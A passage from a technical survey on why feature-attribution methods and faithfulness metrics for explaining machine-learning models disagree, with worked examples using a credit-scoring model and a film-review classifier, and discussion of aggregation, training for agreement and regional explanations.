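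Besides checking stability, Barez and colleagues recommend intervening on a feature to see whether removing it removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. These tests can show that a stable feature is irrelevant to the behaviour. Several candidate explanations may still pass, as both XOR algorithms did in a strict test of this kind. Researchers disagree about whether a good explanation has to be unique.

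## Diagnosing disagreement and making explanations agree

When two explanations of one prediction differ, the lists of features alone don't show why. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a short protocol for finding out:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their references and their value functions, which determine what stands in for a missing feature.
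3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if it survives the first three steps.

### The protocol applied to one case

Suppose a bank scores applicants by $s(u,m) = u + um^2$, where $u$ is the share of the card limit used and $m$ is the number of missed payments. An applicant has used the whole limit and missed two payments, one on a card and one on a loan, so their score is 5.

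One analyst runs KernelSHAP with a clean record, $(0,0)$, as the reference. Another runs integrated gradients in ten steps, and the reference is someone who has used half the card limit and missed no payments. The second analyst also lists missed card payments and missed loan payments separately. KernelSHAP ranks card use first, and integrated gradients ranks it last.

| After each step | KernelSHAP: card use, missed payments | Integrated gradients: card use, missed payments |
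|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3.00, 2.00 | 1.27, 1.87 + 1.87 |
| 1. Combine the two kinds of missed payment | 3.00, 2.00 | 1.27, 3.74 |
| 2. Use (0, 0) as the reference for both | 3.00, 2.00 | 2.54, 3.08 |
| 3. Take 10,000 steps instead of ten | 3.00, 2.00 | 2.33, 2.67 |

Most of the gap is gone, but the two methods still rank the features in opposite orders, so the protocol classes the disagreement as substantive. The remaining gap comes from the term $um^2$, which adds 4 points when both features are present and nothing when either is zero. As with $x_1x_2^2$, the Shapley value splits those points equally, while integrated gradients gives two thirds to the squared feature. Both results are exact, so a "substantive" disagreement doesn't mean that one method is wrong. The bank still has to choose a rule for dividing the 4 points, or tell the applicant that the two features acted together.

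Sarpong and Commey also state a stricter principle, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and neighbourhood. This seems too strict. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value follow different paths from the reference to the input, but with the same fixed reference they agree on any model without interactions. The gap in the last row therefore shows that card use and missed payments interact.

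Nobody can follow the protocol unless analysts report their choices. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for published studies covers these choices and how the scores were prepared for display, since identical attributions can look different if one analyst rescales the scores or drops their signs.

### Averaging and voting

One remedy is to combine the conflicting explanations into a single one. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) describes several ways to do this. The mean of the scores minimises the total squared distance to the original explanations. The median minimises the total absolute distance, which gives an outlying method less influence. A vote uses only the rankings and picks the order that conflicts with them on the fewest pairs of features.

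To justify the mean, Bhatt and colleagues assume that an optimal explanation $\phi^*$ exists and prove that, for $k$ explanations $\phi^{(1)}, \dots, \phi^{(k)}$,

$$\Big\lVert \phi^* - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi^{(j)}\Big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\lVert \phi^* - \phi^{(j)}\big\rVert.$$

They conclude that combining methods does better than using one alone, but the inequality guarantees only that the error of the mean is no larger than the average error of the methods. If one method has an error of 0.1 and another 0.9, the mean can have an error of 0.5, which is much worse than using the first method alone.

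Assuming a single $\phi^*$ is reasonable when the explanations are noisy estimates of the same quantity. Averaging two estimates with independent errors of 0.02 reduces the error to about 0.014, but it doesn't remove errors that the estimates share. For example, if two Shapley programs fill in missing features from the same 100 applicants, averaging their results leaves the error from that sample unchanged. Systematic approximation errors cancel only if they have opposite signs.

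When the methods have different targets, the mean of their scores may measure neither one. For the declined applicant in the opening example, gradient times input gives card use 78% of the total credit and occlusion gives it 36%. The mean, 57%, reflects neither the effect of a small change in the applicant's record nor the effect of removing a feature. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of how fairly explanations treat different groups, uses a weighted average of the methods' scores. It first rescales each method's scores to a common total, and users can set the weights. In the loan example, card use would rank as the main reason for the refusal only if gradient times input got more than about a third of the weight.

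An average of several explanations can also be harder to read than the originals. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, that each attribute the output to a single feature. Their mean, $(-0.5,0.5)$, attributes it equally to both.

Another of their proposals averages over people instead of methods. It explains the model's output for one person by averaging the Shapley values of that person's nearest neighbours in the data, with more weight on closer ones. On a dataset of adult incomes, this cut the average difference between the explanations of similar people from 0.16 to 0.07. Some reduction is almost guaranteed, because similar people share neighbours. But if the model treats a person differently from their neighbours, the averaged explanation won't show it.

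**AGREE.** A plain average trusts every method equally. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, instead give more weight to methods that agree with the others. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each method's scores to ranks.
2. Measure how well each pair of methods agrees. One of their measures finds the cases with the most similar explanations under one method and checks whether the other method also explains them similarly.
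3. Average each method's agreement with the rest to get its weight.
4. Take the weighted average of the ranks.

(The formula printed for the last step cancels the weights, but the reported results differ from a plain average, so the program presumably applied them.)

Pirie and colleagues used a method called AGREE to combine five explanation methods on eight datasets. They tested the combined importances by using them as feature weights in a separate predictor, which classifies a case by its five nearest neighbours. With explanations of individual cases, AGREE matched or beat the plain average on seven of the eight datasets. With importances averaged over a whole dataset, it showed no clear gain.

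AGREE did less well against a baseline that uses no explanation. This baseline, the same predictor with equal weights on all features, did better than AGREE on three datasets, worse on two and equally well on three. The test also doesn't measure faithfulness. If the original neural network relies on a useless feature, a faithful explanation will give that feature weight and make the second predictor worse.

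Weighting by agreement also favors methods that are similar to one another. If an analyst combines the gradient, SmoothGrad and occlusion, the first two will usually agree and outweigh occlusion, even if it is more suitable. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) likewise finds that two aggregation methods depend heavily on the quality of the explanations they combine.

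### Training the model for agreement

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. During training, they compute two explanations of each prediction, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and reward the network when they correlate. The network minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} \;-\; \lambda\big[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big],$$

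where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction loss, $s$ is the correlation between the ranks and $p$ the correlation between the raw scores. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement, so the minus sign must be what they intended. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on agreement.

They used the plain gradient and integrated gradients as the two explanations, because training requires differentiable methods. On a dataset of California house prices, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods outside the training objective, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME.

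The loss of accuracy varied. The table gives test accuracy for $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.75$, the value of $\mu$ used in most experiments.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats a linear model, which is easier to explain. By that standard, training for agreement works well on Bank Marketing and Electricity. On California Housing, the network loses about half of its advantage over the linear model. In one setting there, with $\mu = 0$, its accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's, although the paper says all its models stay more accurate than the linear model.

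The researchers also checked whether training for agreement made the explanations uninformative. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature reached the top five. With training for agreement, this rate fell from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, but rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing. It fell in most of the 18 comparisons, so the training doesn't seem to make explanations uninformative in general.

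Networks trained this way became more linear, which would also reduce LIME's sampling noise and the approximation error of integrated gradients. But linearity doesn't fully account for the improved agreement, because a standard penalty on large weights made networks similarly linear and barely improved agreement.

All of these gains apply only to a new model. An explanation of the new model doesn't show why the old one refused someone a loan, which is part of the reason Bove and colleagues consider this approach backwards. The objection is weaker before a bank starts using a model, when a developer choosing between two networks of similar accuracy could reasonably prefer the one whose explanations depend less on the explanation method.

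### Dividing the input space

A third approach keeps the model and looks for groups of inputs on which the methods already agree. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, start by splitting a model into a constant, an effect $f_i$ for each feature alone, and an interaction $f_S$ for each larger set of features $S$. Three common methods, all with marginal draws for missing features, then differ only in how much of each interaction they count:

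| Method | Credit to feature $i$ | $x_1$ in $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $f_i$ only | 0 |
| SHAP | $f_i$ plus an equal share of each interaction | 1/2 |
| Permutation importance, for one case | $f_i$ plus the whole of each interaction | 1 |

The last column assumes independent features that average zero. If a model has no interactions between features, the three methods give the same answer, so any disagreement between them on individual cases proves that features interact.

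Laberge and colleagues use this result to build functional decomposition trees (FD-Trees), which are decision trees that divide the data to leave as little interaction as possible within each region. For example, suppose a model returns $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least zero and $x_2$ otherwise. A split near $x_1 = 0$ leaves a linear model on each side. The analyst then explains each case using only reference cases from the same region.

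Laberge and colleagues fitted 540 FD-Trees to 60 random forests and boosted tree models trained on six datasets. Disagreement fell, but using smaller regions can cause that by itself. Cases within a small region have similar outputs, so their attributions are smaller and so are the gaps between them. Even randomly chosen regions reduced disagreement. The researchers therefore also tried an ordinary decision tree that groups cases with similar outputs. It shrank the attributions most, but the FD-Trees reduced disagreement more, which is good evidence that removing interactions matters.

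One of their random forests predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Across the whole dataset, permutation importance ranks the working-day feature second, SHAP ranks it fourth, and partial dependence gives it no importance. All the FD-Trees for this dataset split on that feature first. On working days the hour matters most at rush hour, and on other days it matters most in the afternoon. The methods originally disagreed because the model had learned this interaction, which a single ranking couldn't express.

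Herbinger and colleagues developed GRANITE, which extends the approach to dependence between features. It can also look for regions where marginal and conditional explanations coincide. They tested it on the bicycle data, and the table shows how much of the original disagreement between explanations of individual predictions remained on test data.

| Source of disagreement | Model | 2 regions | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
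|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Interactions | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Dependence | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Dependence | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Dependence | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

Explanations shrink in small regions, and these percentages don't correct for that, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The experiments reduced interactions and dependence separately, and removing both could take many more regions. Herbinger and colleagues say that GRANITE works best when a model's behaviour changes abruptly. If an effect changes smoothly, a few regions can't capture it.

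Using a region also changes who the applicant is compared with. In the invented case with $s = u + um^2$, suppose a tree puts applicants with exactly two missed payments in one region, where the score is $5u$. Others in the region use half their limit on average, so compared with them, the applicant gets 2.50 points for card use and none for missed payments. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients now agree exactly, but only because everyone in the comparison has missed two payments. An applicant given this explanation without a description of the region might conclude that missed payments had nothing to do with the refusal.

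Regions help only with disagreements that come from interactions or dependence. The loan model in the opening example has no interactions for an FD-Tree to split on, yet gradient times input and occlusion rank its features in opposite orders. Regions also do not remove sampling noise. Each region has fewer reference cases, which makes averages noisier, although the cases are also more alike. Where the regional explanations agree, an analyst can use any of the matching methods and get the same result.

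### When agreement counts as evidence

According to *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), two methods that work differently but give similar results are probably about equally faithful. They could also be equally unfaithful, and the paper warns that some methods correlate by design.

In the opening loan example, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all rank missed payments first when the reference is a clean record. If the reference is someone with an unused card and one missed payment, all three give 0.95 points to missed payments and 1.60 to card use, so card use ranks first. The three methods agree in both cases because they use the same reference and the model has no interactions. Their agreement shows that the choice of method doesn't matter here, but it isn't evidence that either reference is the right one.

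A vote among explanation methods can hide a shared assumption in the same way. Herbinger and colleagues use the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, in which $x_3$ is either −1 or 1 and $x_4$ tends to follow it. At $x_4 = 1$, partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance all use marginal draws and give $x_4$ a credit of 2, while conditional partial dependence gives 2.76. A three-to-one vote for 2 would only reflect how many of the methods ignore the correlation between $x_3$ and $x_4$.

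Agreement is more informative when the methods differ in the assumption that is in doubt. For instance, if marginal and conditional values both rank income first, that result doesn't depend on how the analyst handled correlated features. For this reason, Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers should test claims about stable explanations with several methods. They compare claiming stability without naming a method to claiming statistical significance without naming a test.

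*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that when equally accurate models have similar explanations, those explanations tend to be closer to the true structure of the data. Such agreement may help a researcher who wants to learn about the data.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if a developer has trained for it. Schwarzschild and colleagues' training rewarded a match between the gradient and integrated gradients, so that match can't serve as an independent check. A match between LIME and SmoothGrad is somewhat better evidence, since neither was part of the training objective, but they may agree mainly because the network has become more linear.

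## Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers have proposed many scores for faithfulness, usually called faithfulness metrics, but these metrics disagree with one another. Scoring competing explanations and keeping the best one may therefore not settle a disagreement between them. Most of the metrics are computed by changing the input, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Some of the disagreements between metrics would remain even if every score were exact.

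### Three metrics and a small model

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output we want to explain. Some explanations of text classifiers just name a set $R$ of important words, called a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two metrics for rationales:

- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the score when the model sees only the named words: $s(x) - s(x^{R})$. Lower is better.
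- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the score when the model sees everything except the named words: $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$. Higher is better.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a metric for attributions. If we subtract a change $I$ from the input, an attribution $\phi$ implies that the score will fall by $\phi^\top I$, the sum of each feature's attribution times its change. **Infidelity** is the average squared error of that prediction over random changes, so lower is better:

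$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose a classifier scores how positive a film review is from three words, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when removed:

$$s = (x_1 \text{ or } x_2)\,(0.6 + 0.4\,x_3).$$

Let $x_1$ be "superb", $x_2$ "excellent" and $x_3$ "truly". The first bracket is 1 if the review contains "superb", "excellent" or both. A review with all three words scores 1.

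| Words named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| truly | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| superb, excellent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| superb, truly | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If an explanation can name only one word, "superb" scores best on sufficiency and "truly" scores best on comprehensiveness. "Superb" brings the model's score to 0.6 by itself, but removing it changes nothing because "excellent" is still there. "Truly" doesn't raise the score by itself, but no other word can replace it. Allowing two words doesn't help, since the metrics then rank "superb, excellent" and "superb, truly" in opposite orders. Naming all three words would get a perfect score on both metrics but wouldn't show which words mattered most. This example has no sampling noise or approximation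 error, so more computation wouldn't remove the conflict.

Infidelity can rank the same two explanations differently depending on how many words the test removes at once. With a reference of zero, occlusion gives the three words $(0, 0, 0.4)$ and the Shapley values are about $(0.37, 0.37, 0.27)$. If the test removes one word at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of about 0.10. If it removes all three words at once, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and occlusion has 0.36, because occlusion's attributions add up to only 0.4 while the model's output falls by 1.

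Yeh and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to one feature at a time. After an adjustment for units, occlusion has the lowest infidelity for removing one feature at a time, and Shapley values have the lowest for removing random sets of features with the Shapley weights. An analyst can therefore determine which method scores best by choosing the changes. This helps explain why Han and colleagues found that each method did best on changes like those in its own neighbourhood.

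*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) points out that whether a set of features counts as sufficient also depends on what replaces the removed features.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rate a different explanation best. With all four features present, the model scores 20. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and the other two metrics use the two features with the highest attributions.

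| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on features that sometimes help and sometimes hurt.

### Comparisons on trained models

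These examples prove that metrics can conflict, but not that they often do. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on five tabular datasets:

- Prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds noise to the top $k$ features and measures the average change in the output.
- Ablation alters the features in order of importance and tracks how fast the model's performance falls.
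- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with that of the others.

Barr and colleagues, who worked at the bank Capital One, used the metrics to rank explanations from DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, each with four references. They concluded that the rankings showed little consensus. But in their list of the top three explanations for each dataset, PGI and ablation have the same three in the same order on all five datasets, and only bottleneck distance differs. Bottleneck distance measures how similar explanations are, and the researchers acknowledge that it would probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates were poor.

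PGI also depended heavily on its settings. For integrated gradients on a spam-detection network, the best reference was a sample from the opposite class when $k$ was 11 or less, a sample of the training data when $k$ was 12 to 41, and the median input when $k$ was higher.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a much larger comparison of 17 explanation methods, using 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each method, they tested whether metrics of the same kind gave it more similar ranks than chance would. On images, the metrics passed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and expected gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The 27% is an average over all three kinds of metric, not just faithfulness. Failing the test doesn't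 prove that metrics disagree, because a test on only a few ranks can easily miss real agreement.

More recent results show partial agreement. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 explanation methods on models that process the text, layout and images of documents. Across eight datasets, five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another, including sufficiency and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). AOPC measures how quickly the model's score falls as the test removes features in order of importance. Its agreement with sufficiency is encouraging because AOPC is closely related to comprehensiveness, which conflicted with sufficiency in the film review. However, the simplest gradient-based methods ranked near the bottom on most metrics, and a few clearly weak methods can produce a high correlation even when metrics disagree about the better ones.

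Neither infidelity nor monotonicity, a yes-or-no test, correlated with any other faithfulness metric. But neither separated the explanation methods, because monotonicity was nearly always 0 and infidelity was almost the same for most methods. Their lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence that they measure something different.

Sometimes the metrics clearly measure different things. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder by intervening on those features. SHAP had a correlation of 0.256 on a test of importance but −0.054 on a test of direction, where the weights of a simple linear classifier reached 0.410. A researcher would therefore choose SHAP to find out which features matter and the classifier's weights to find out the direction of their effects.

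Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to score explanations with several metrics and report where the metrics disagree. This makes selective reporting harder, but readers still have to decide which metrics to rely on.

### Tests with a known answer

If we know that one explanation is better than another, we can check whether a metric ranks it higher. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks such a pair correctly.

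Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, ran a similar test with deliberately damaged explanations. They turned each explanation into curves that give a feature's effect at each of its values, then added noise to the curves or shuffled them so that the effects belonged to the wrong values. On 13 real datasets, they checked whether each metric ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one.

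Faithfulness correlation, a metric from Bhatt and colleagues, was right 98.0% of the time. It replaces random sets of features and checks whether the output falls most when the replaced features have the largest total attribution. Selbæk and Hammer's own metric was right 96.7% of the time. It adds up the effects in an explanation to predict the model's output on new cases and scores the accuracy of those predictions.

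Infidelity was right 96% of the time under the heaviest noise but only 35% of the time for shuffled curves, so it usually ranked the shuffled explanation higher. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because shuffling preserves the sizes of the effects, which largely determine infidelity. Mismatched units may also have contributed, because the two tested infidelity with small random changes, for which the formula needs slopes, whereas SHAP values are contributions.

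The two most accurate faithfulness metrics can almost always detect a badly damaged explanation, but they often disagree about which undamaged explanation is best, which is the choice an analyst usually faces. When both metrics were used to rank the same four undamaged explanation methods on the same model and data, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.45.

A metric can also pass this test without measuring faithfulness. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, was right 95.8% of the time. But Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that is the same for every input has perfect max-sensitivity, even if it has nothing to do with the model.

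Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to use explanations that were perfect by construction. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of simple shapes and marked the pixels that a tree checked for each prediction. They expected a score of 1 from three of the metrics and 0 from the infidelity metric.

| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
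|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Faithfulness estimate is similar to faithfulness correlation but changes one region at a time. AOPC comes from region perturbation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for practical use. They suggest that the textured images made the results worse because replacing pixels produced images unlike the training data.

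The explanations were probably not perfect for every metric, though. The pixels came from the tree's actual path, but their weights came from impurity, a quantity that guides how a tree splits its training data. Faithfulness correlation tests whether these weights match how much the output changes when someone blacks out the pixels, and they need not match. Region perturbation reports an average fall in the output, which need not equal 1 even for a correct explanation. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from a difference between what the metrics measure and what the explanations describe.

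### The three parts of a test

Besides their four-feature example, Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to see exactly where metrics differ. They describe a test of faithfulness by three choices:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs that the test sets against the original;
- the assessment rule, which determines what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation rule, which combines the assessments into one number.

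For an explanation $e$, this gives

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment rule and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule. They call a particular set of choices a specification. In infidelity, each comparison is a random change to the input. The assessment is the squared error of the attribution's prediction, with a minus sign so that higher is better, and the aggregation is an average.

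Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The metrics fall into three groups.

| Group | Metric | Comparison | What counts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random changes | Attributions predict the size of the change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | Attribution totals rise and fall with the drops in score |
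| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | The score falls |
| Dependence | AOPC | Alter top features, in growing sets | The score falls quickly |
| Dependence | PGI | Add noise to top features | The score changes in either direction |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | The score stays high |
| Retained support | Insertion | Restore top features to a blurred image | The score recovers quickly |
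| Retained support | PGU | Add noise to all but the top features | The score stays the same |

PGU is the prediction gap on unimportant features.

The two **correspondence** metrics treat an attribution as a set of numerical predictions, but they differ in how exact the predictions must be. Multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change faithfulness correlation, but it makes infidelity much worse if the original attributions were accurate.

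**Dependence** tests check whether the output relies on the features an explanation names. Suppose a model scores a review 0.7 for positive sentiment, and removing the word "but" raises the score to 0.9. Comprehensiveness gives an explanation that names "but" a score of −0.2, because the word lowered the review's score. A metric that counts absolute changes, as PGI does, gives it 0.2. Whether "but" belongs in the explanation depends on whether the user wants reasons for the positive score or all the words that affected it.

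**Retained support** tests take an explanation to mean that the named features are enough, or that the other features make no difference. The word "superb" did better on these tests than on dependence tests because the other word of praise could replace it. The groups of tests are most likely to disagree when a model can reach the same output in several ways.

### Three readings of the disagreement

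Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why researchers have so many metrics. They may hold rival concepts of faithfulness. They may share one concept that leaves some choices open. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but have only imperfect ways of measuring it.

They argue that the eight metrics share a concept and differ mostly because it leaves some choices open. All eight judge an explanation by comparing its claim with the model's outputs, but they differ in what they count as the claim, which altered inputs it covers and how strictly it must hold. A list of words isn't a definite enough claim to check for accuracy. If the list includes "superb", that could mean that the score depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce a high score. We can't choose between these meanings by requiring the explanation to be accurate, so we have to choose based on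 the user's purpose.

This reading fits the film review well. The word "superb" isn't necessary for the score, but it is enough to produce most of it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give opposite rankings because they test these different claims, and both results are correct. Disagreement would support this reading if it persisted when the metrics were exact but disappeared once people agreed on the claim and the comparisons. The conflict within infidelity is an example, because it disappears once we decide which words the test removes.

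Under the imperfect-measures reading, metrics should converge as researchers improve them. Shanklin and colleagues reject this reading as the main explanation. They argue that the metrics define different quantities, because each rewritten metric reproduces the original exactly. This argument seems incomplete, since two exactly defined quantities can still be imperfect measures of a third, as two exam scores can be of one skill. The strong correlations that Saifullah and colleagues found are what we would expect if several metrics partly measured the same thing. Some failures are also clearly technical, such as a yes-or-no metric that is nearly always 0. Shanklin and colleagues allow that all three readings can be true at once, and that some choices, such as the reference, could be matters of either definition or measurement.

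Tests of the reasoning that language models write are a clearer case of imperfect measurement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that label such reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. They agreed on 73% of 10,276 cases, but much of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. If the classifiers are meant to apply the same definition of "faithful", at least one must often be wrong, and better classifiers should agree more. But improving the classifiers might not increase agreement if their makers understood the word differently.

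If two people had different concepts of faithfulness, they could agree on what an explanation claims about the outputs and on the result of every test, yet still disagree about whether it is faithful. One of them might require a faithful explanation to describe the model's internal computation. No test based on outputs could satisfy that person, because two networks can compute identical outputs in different ways, as the XOR algorithms showed.

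The framework can't provide much evidence against this reading. The only information it lets an assessment take from the model is the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. Any metric that fits the framework therefore judges explanations by the model's outputs, so all eight unsurprisingly share that standard. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to metrics of this kind. For these metrics, open choices seem to best explain the conflicts in the worked examples, while measurement problems probably account for some of the low correlations on trained models. We can't determine from the published comparisons how much each contributes, because they rarely hold the claim fixed and change only how it is measured.

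The framework is also limited to attributions and rationales for single predictions, and it keeps the model fixed, which excludes tests that remove features and retrain the model. Its division into three parts isn't always unique, because some calculations could belong to either the assessment or the aggregation. The researchers chose the eight metrics for variety, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. The framework identifies the choices but doesn't determine which to make, although the paper later examines some of them for notices of denied credit.

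Metrics outside these limits also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models write. The tests disagreed in 48% of cases on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, on average across four models. The LessWrong forum post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which experiments that disable parts of a network often differ. It finds that faithfulness scores for three published circuits inside language models are highly sensitive to such differences.

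## Whether a good explanation must be defined first

Faithfulness metrics can't settle a disagreement between explanations until someone chooses which claim to test. Many researchers go further and hold that nobody can settle such a disagreement without first defining a good explanation. Their argument has two steps:

1. Without a target quantity, nothing makes either of two conflicting explanations wrong.
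2. With a target quantity, any remaining difference is an error, and analysts can measure it.

If the first step is right, a definition is necessary for settling a disagreement. If the second is right, a definition is also sufficient.

### Why a target quantity is needed

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision. The model is a function with many properties, such as its slopes at the applicant's record and the distance from there to the nearest approval. Each explanation method reports some of these properties, and nothing in the function determines which of them is the explanation. They compare the problem to clustering, in which a program sorts data into groups without being given a correct grouping. A shop can group its customers by age or by what they buy, and which grouping is better depends on what the shop wants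 the groups for.

Even though we know the whole formula of the loan model in the opening example, we can't say whether card use or missed payments mattered more until we choose whether to measure the local slope or the effect of removing a feature.

The first step is too strong in one respect, though, because we can reject some explanations without fully defining a good one. Günther and colleagues describe an explanation that returns the largest number in the input, whatever the model is. We can reject it because any account of a model has to depend on the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that sanity checks can exclude unreasonable methods in this way. But to choose between two explanations that meet such a requirement, we need a target quantity.

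### Why a target quantity is not enough

The second step works well for the loan. If the question is how far the score would fall without the missed payments, the answer is 2.85, and gradient times input is off by 2.40. It works less well when nobody knows the exact value, as with conditional Shapley values on real data. Analysts can usually measure the error in estimates of those values only in simulations.

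A bigger problem is that every method already has its own target quantity. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) objects that LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance. LIME with enough samples is always right by that definition, and any rival method is right by its own, so their disagreement remains unresolved.

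Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explanation needs a clear interpretation as well as a formula. They treat an explanation as a statistic that summarises a function, much as the mean and the median summarise a set of incomes. Economists know what each of those is useful for and don't need a benchmark to decide which is better. In the paper's terms, a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and the link between the two is clear. They think counterfactual explanations meet this standard, because "what would need to change?" is a clear question. They argue that feature attributions don't, because methods that are all said to measure importance give very different answers.

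This criticism seems too harsh on the simpler attribution methods. Occlusion and the gradient both have clear meanings, since occlusion measures the effect of removing a feature and the gradient measures the effect of changing it slightly. The word "importance" is unclear because people use it for both.

### The impossibility theorems

An explanation can have a precise definition, and a program can compute it correctly, without its answering the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

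- A method is **complete** if its attributions add up as those of integrated gradients do, with the average output on the reference data as the starting point: $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
- A method is **linear** if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, then $\phi_j$ must be what the method would give for $f_j$ alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

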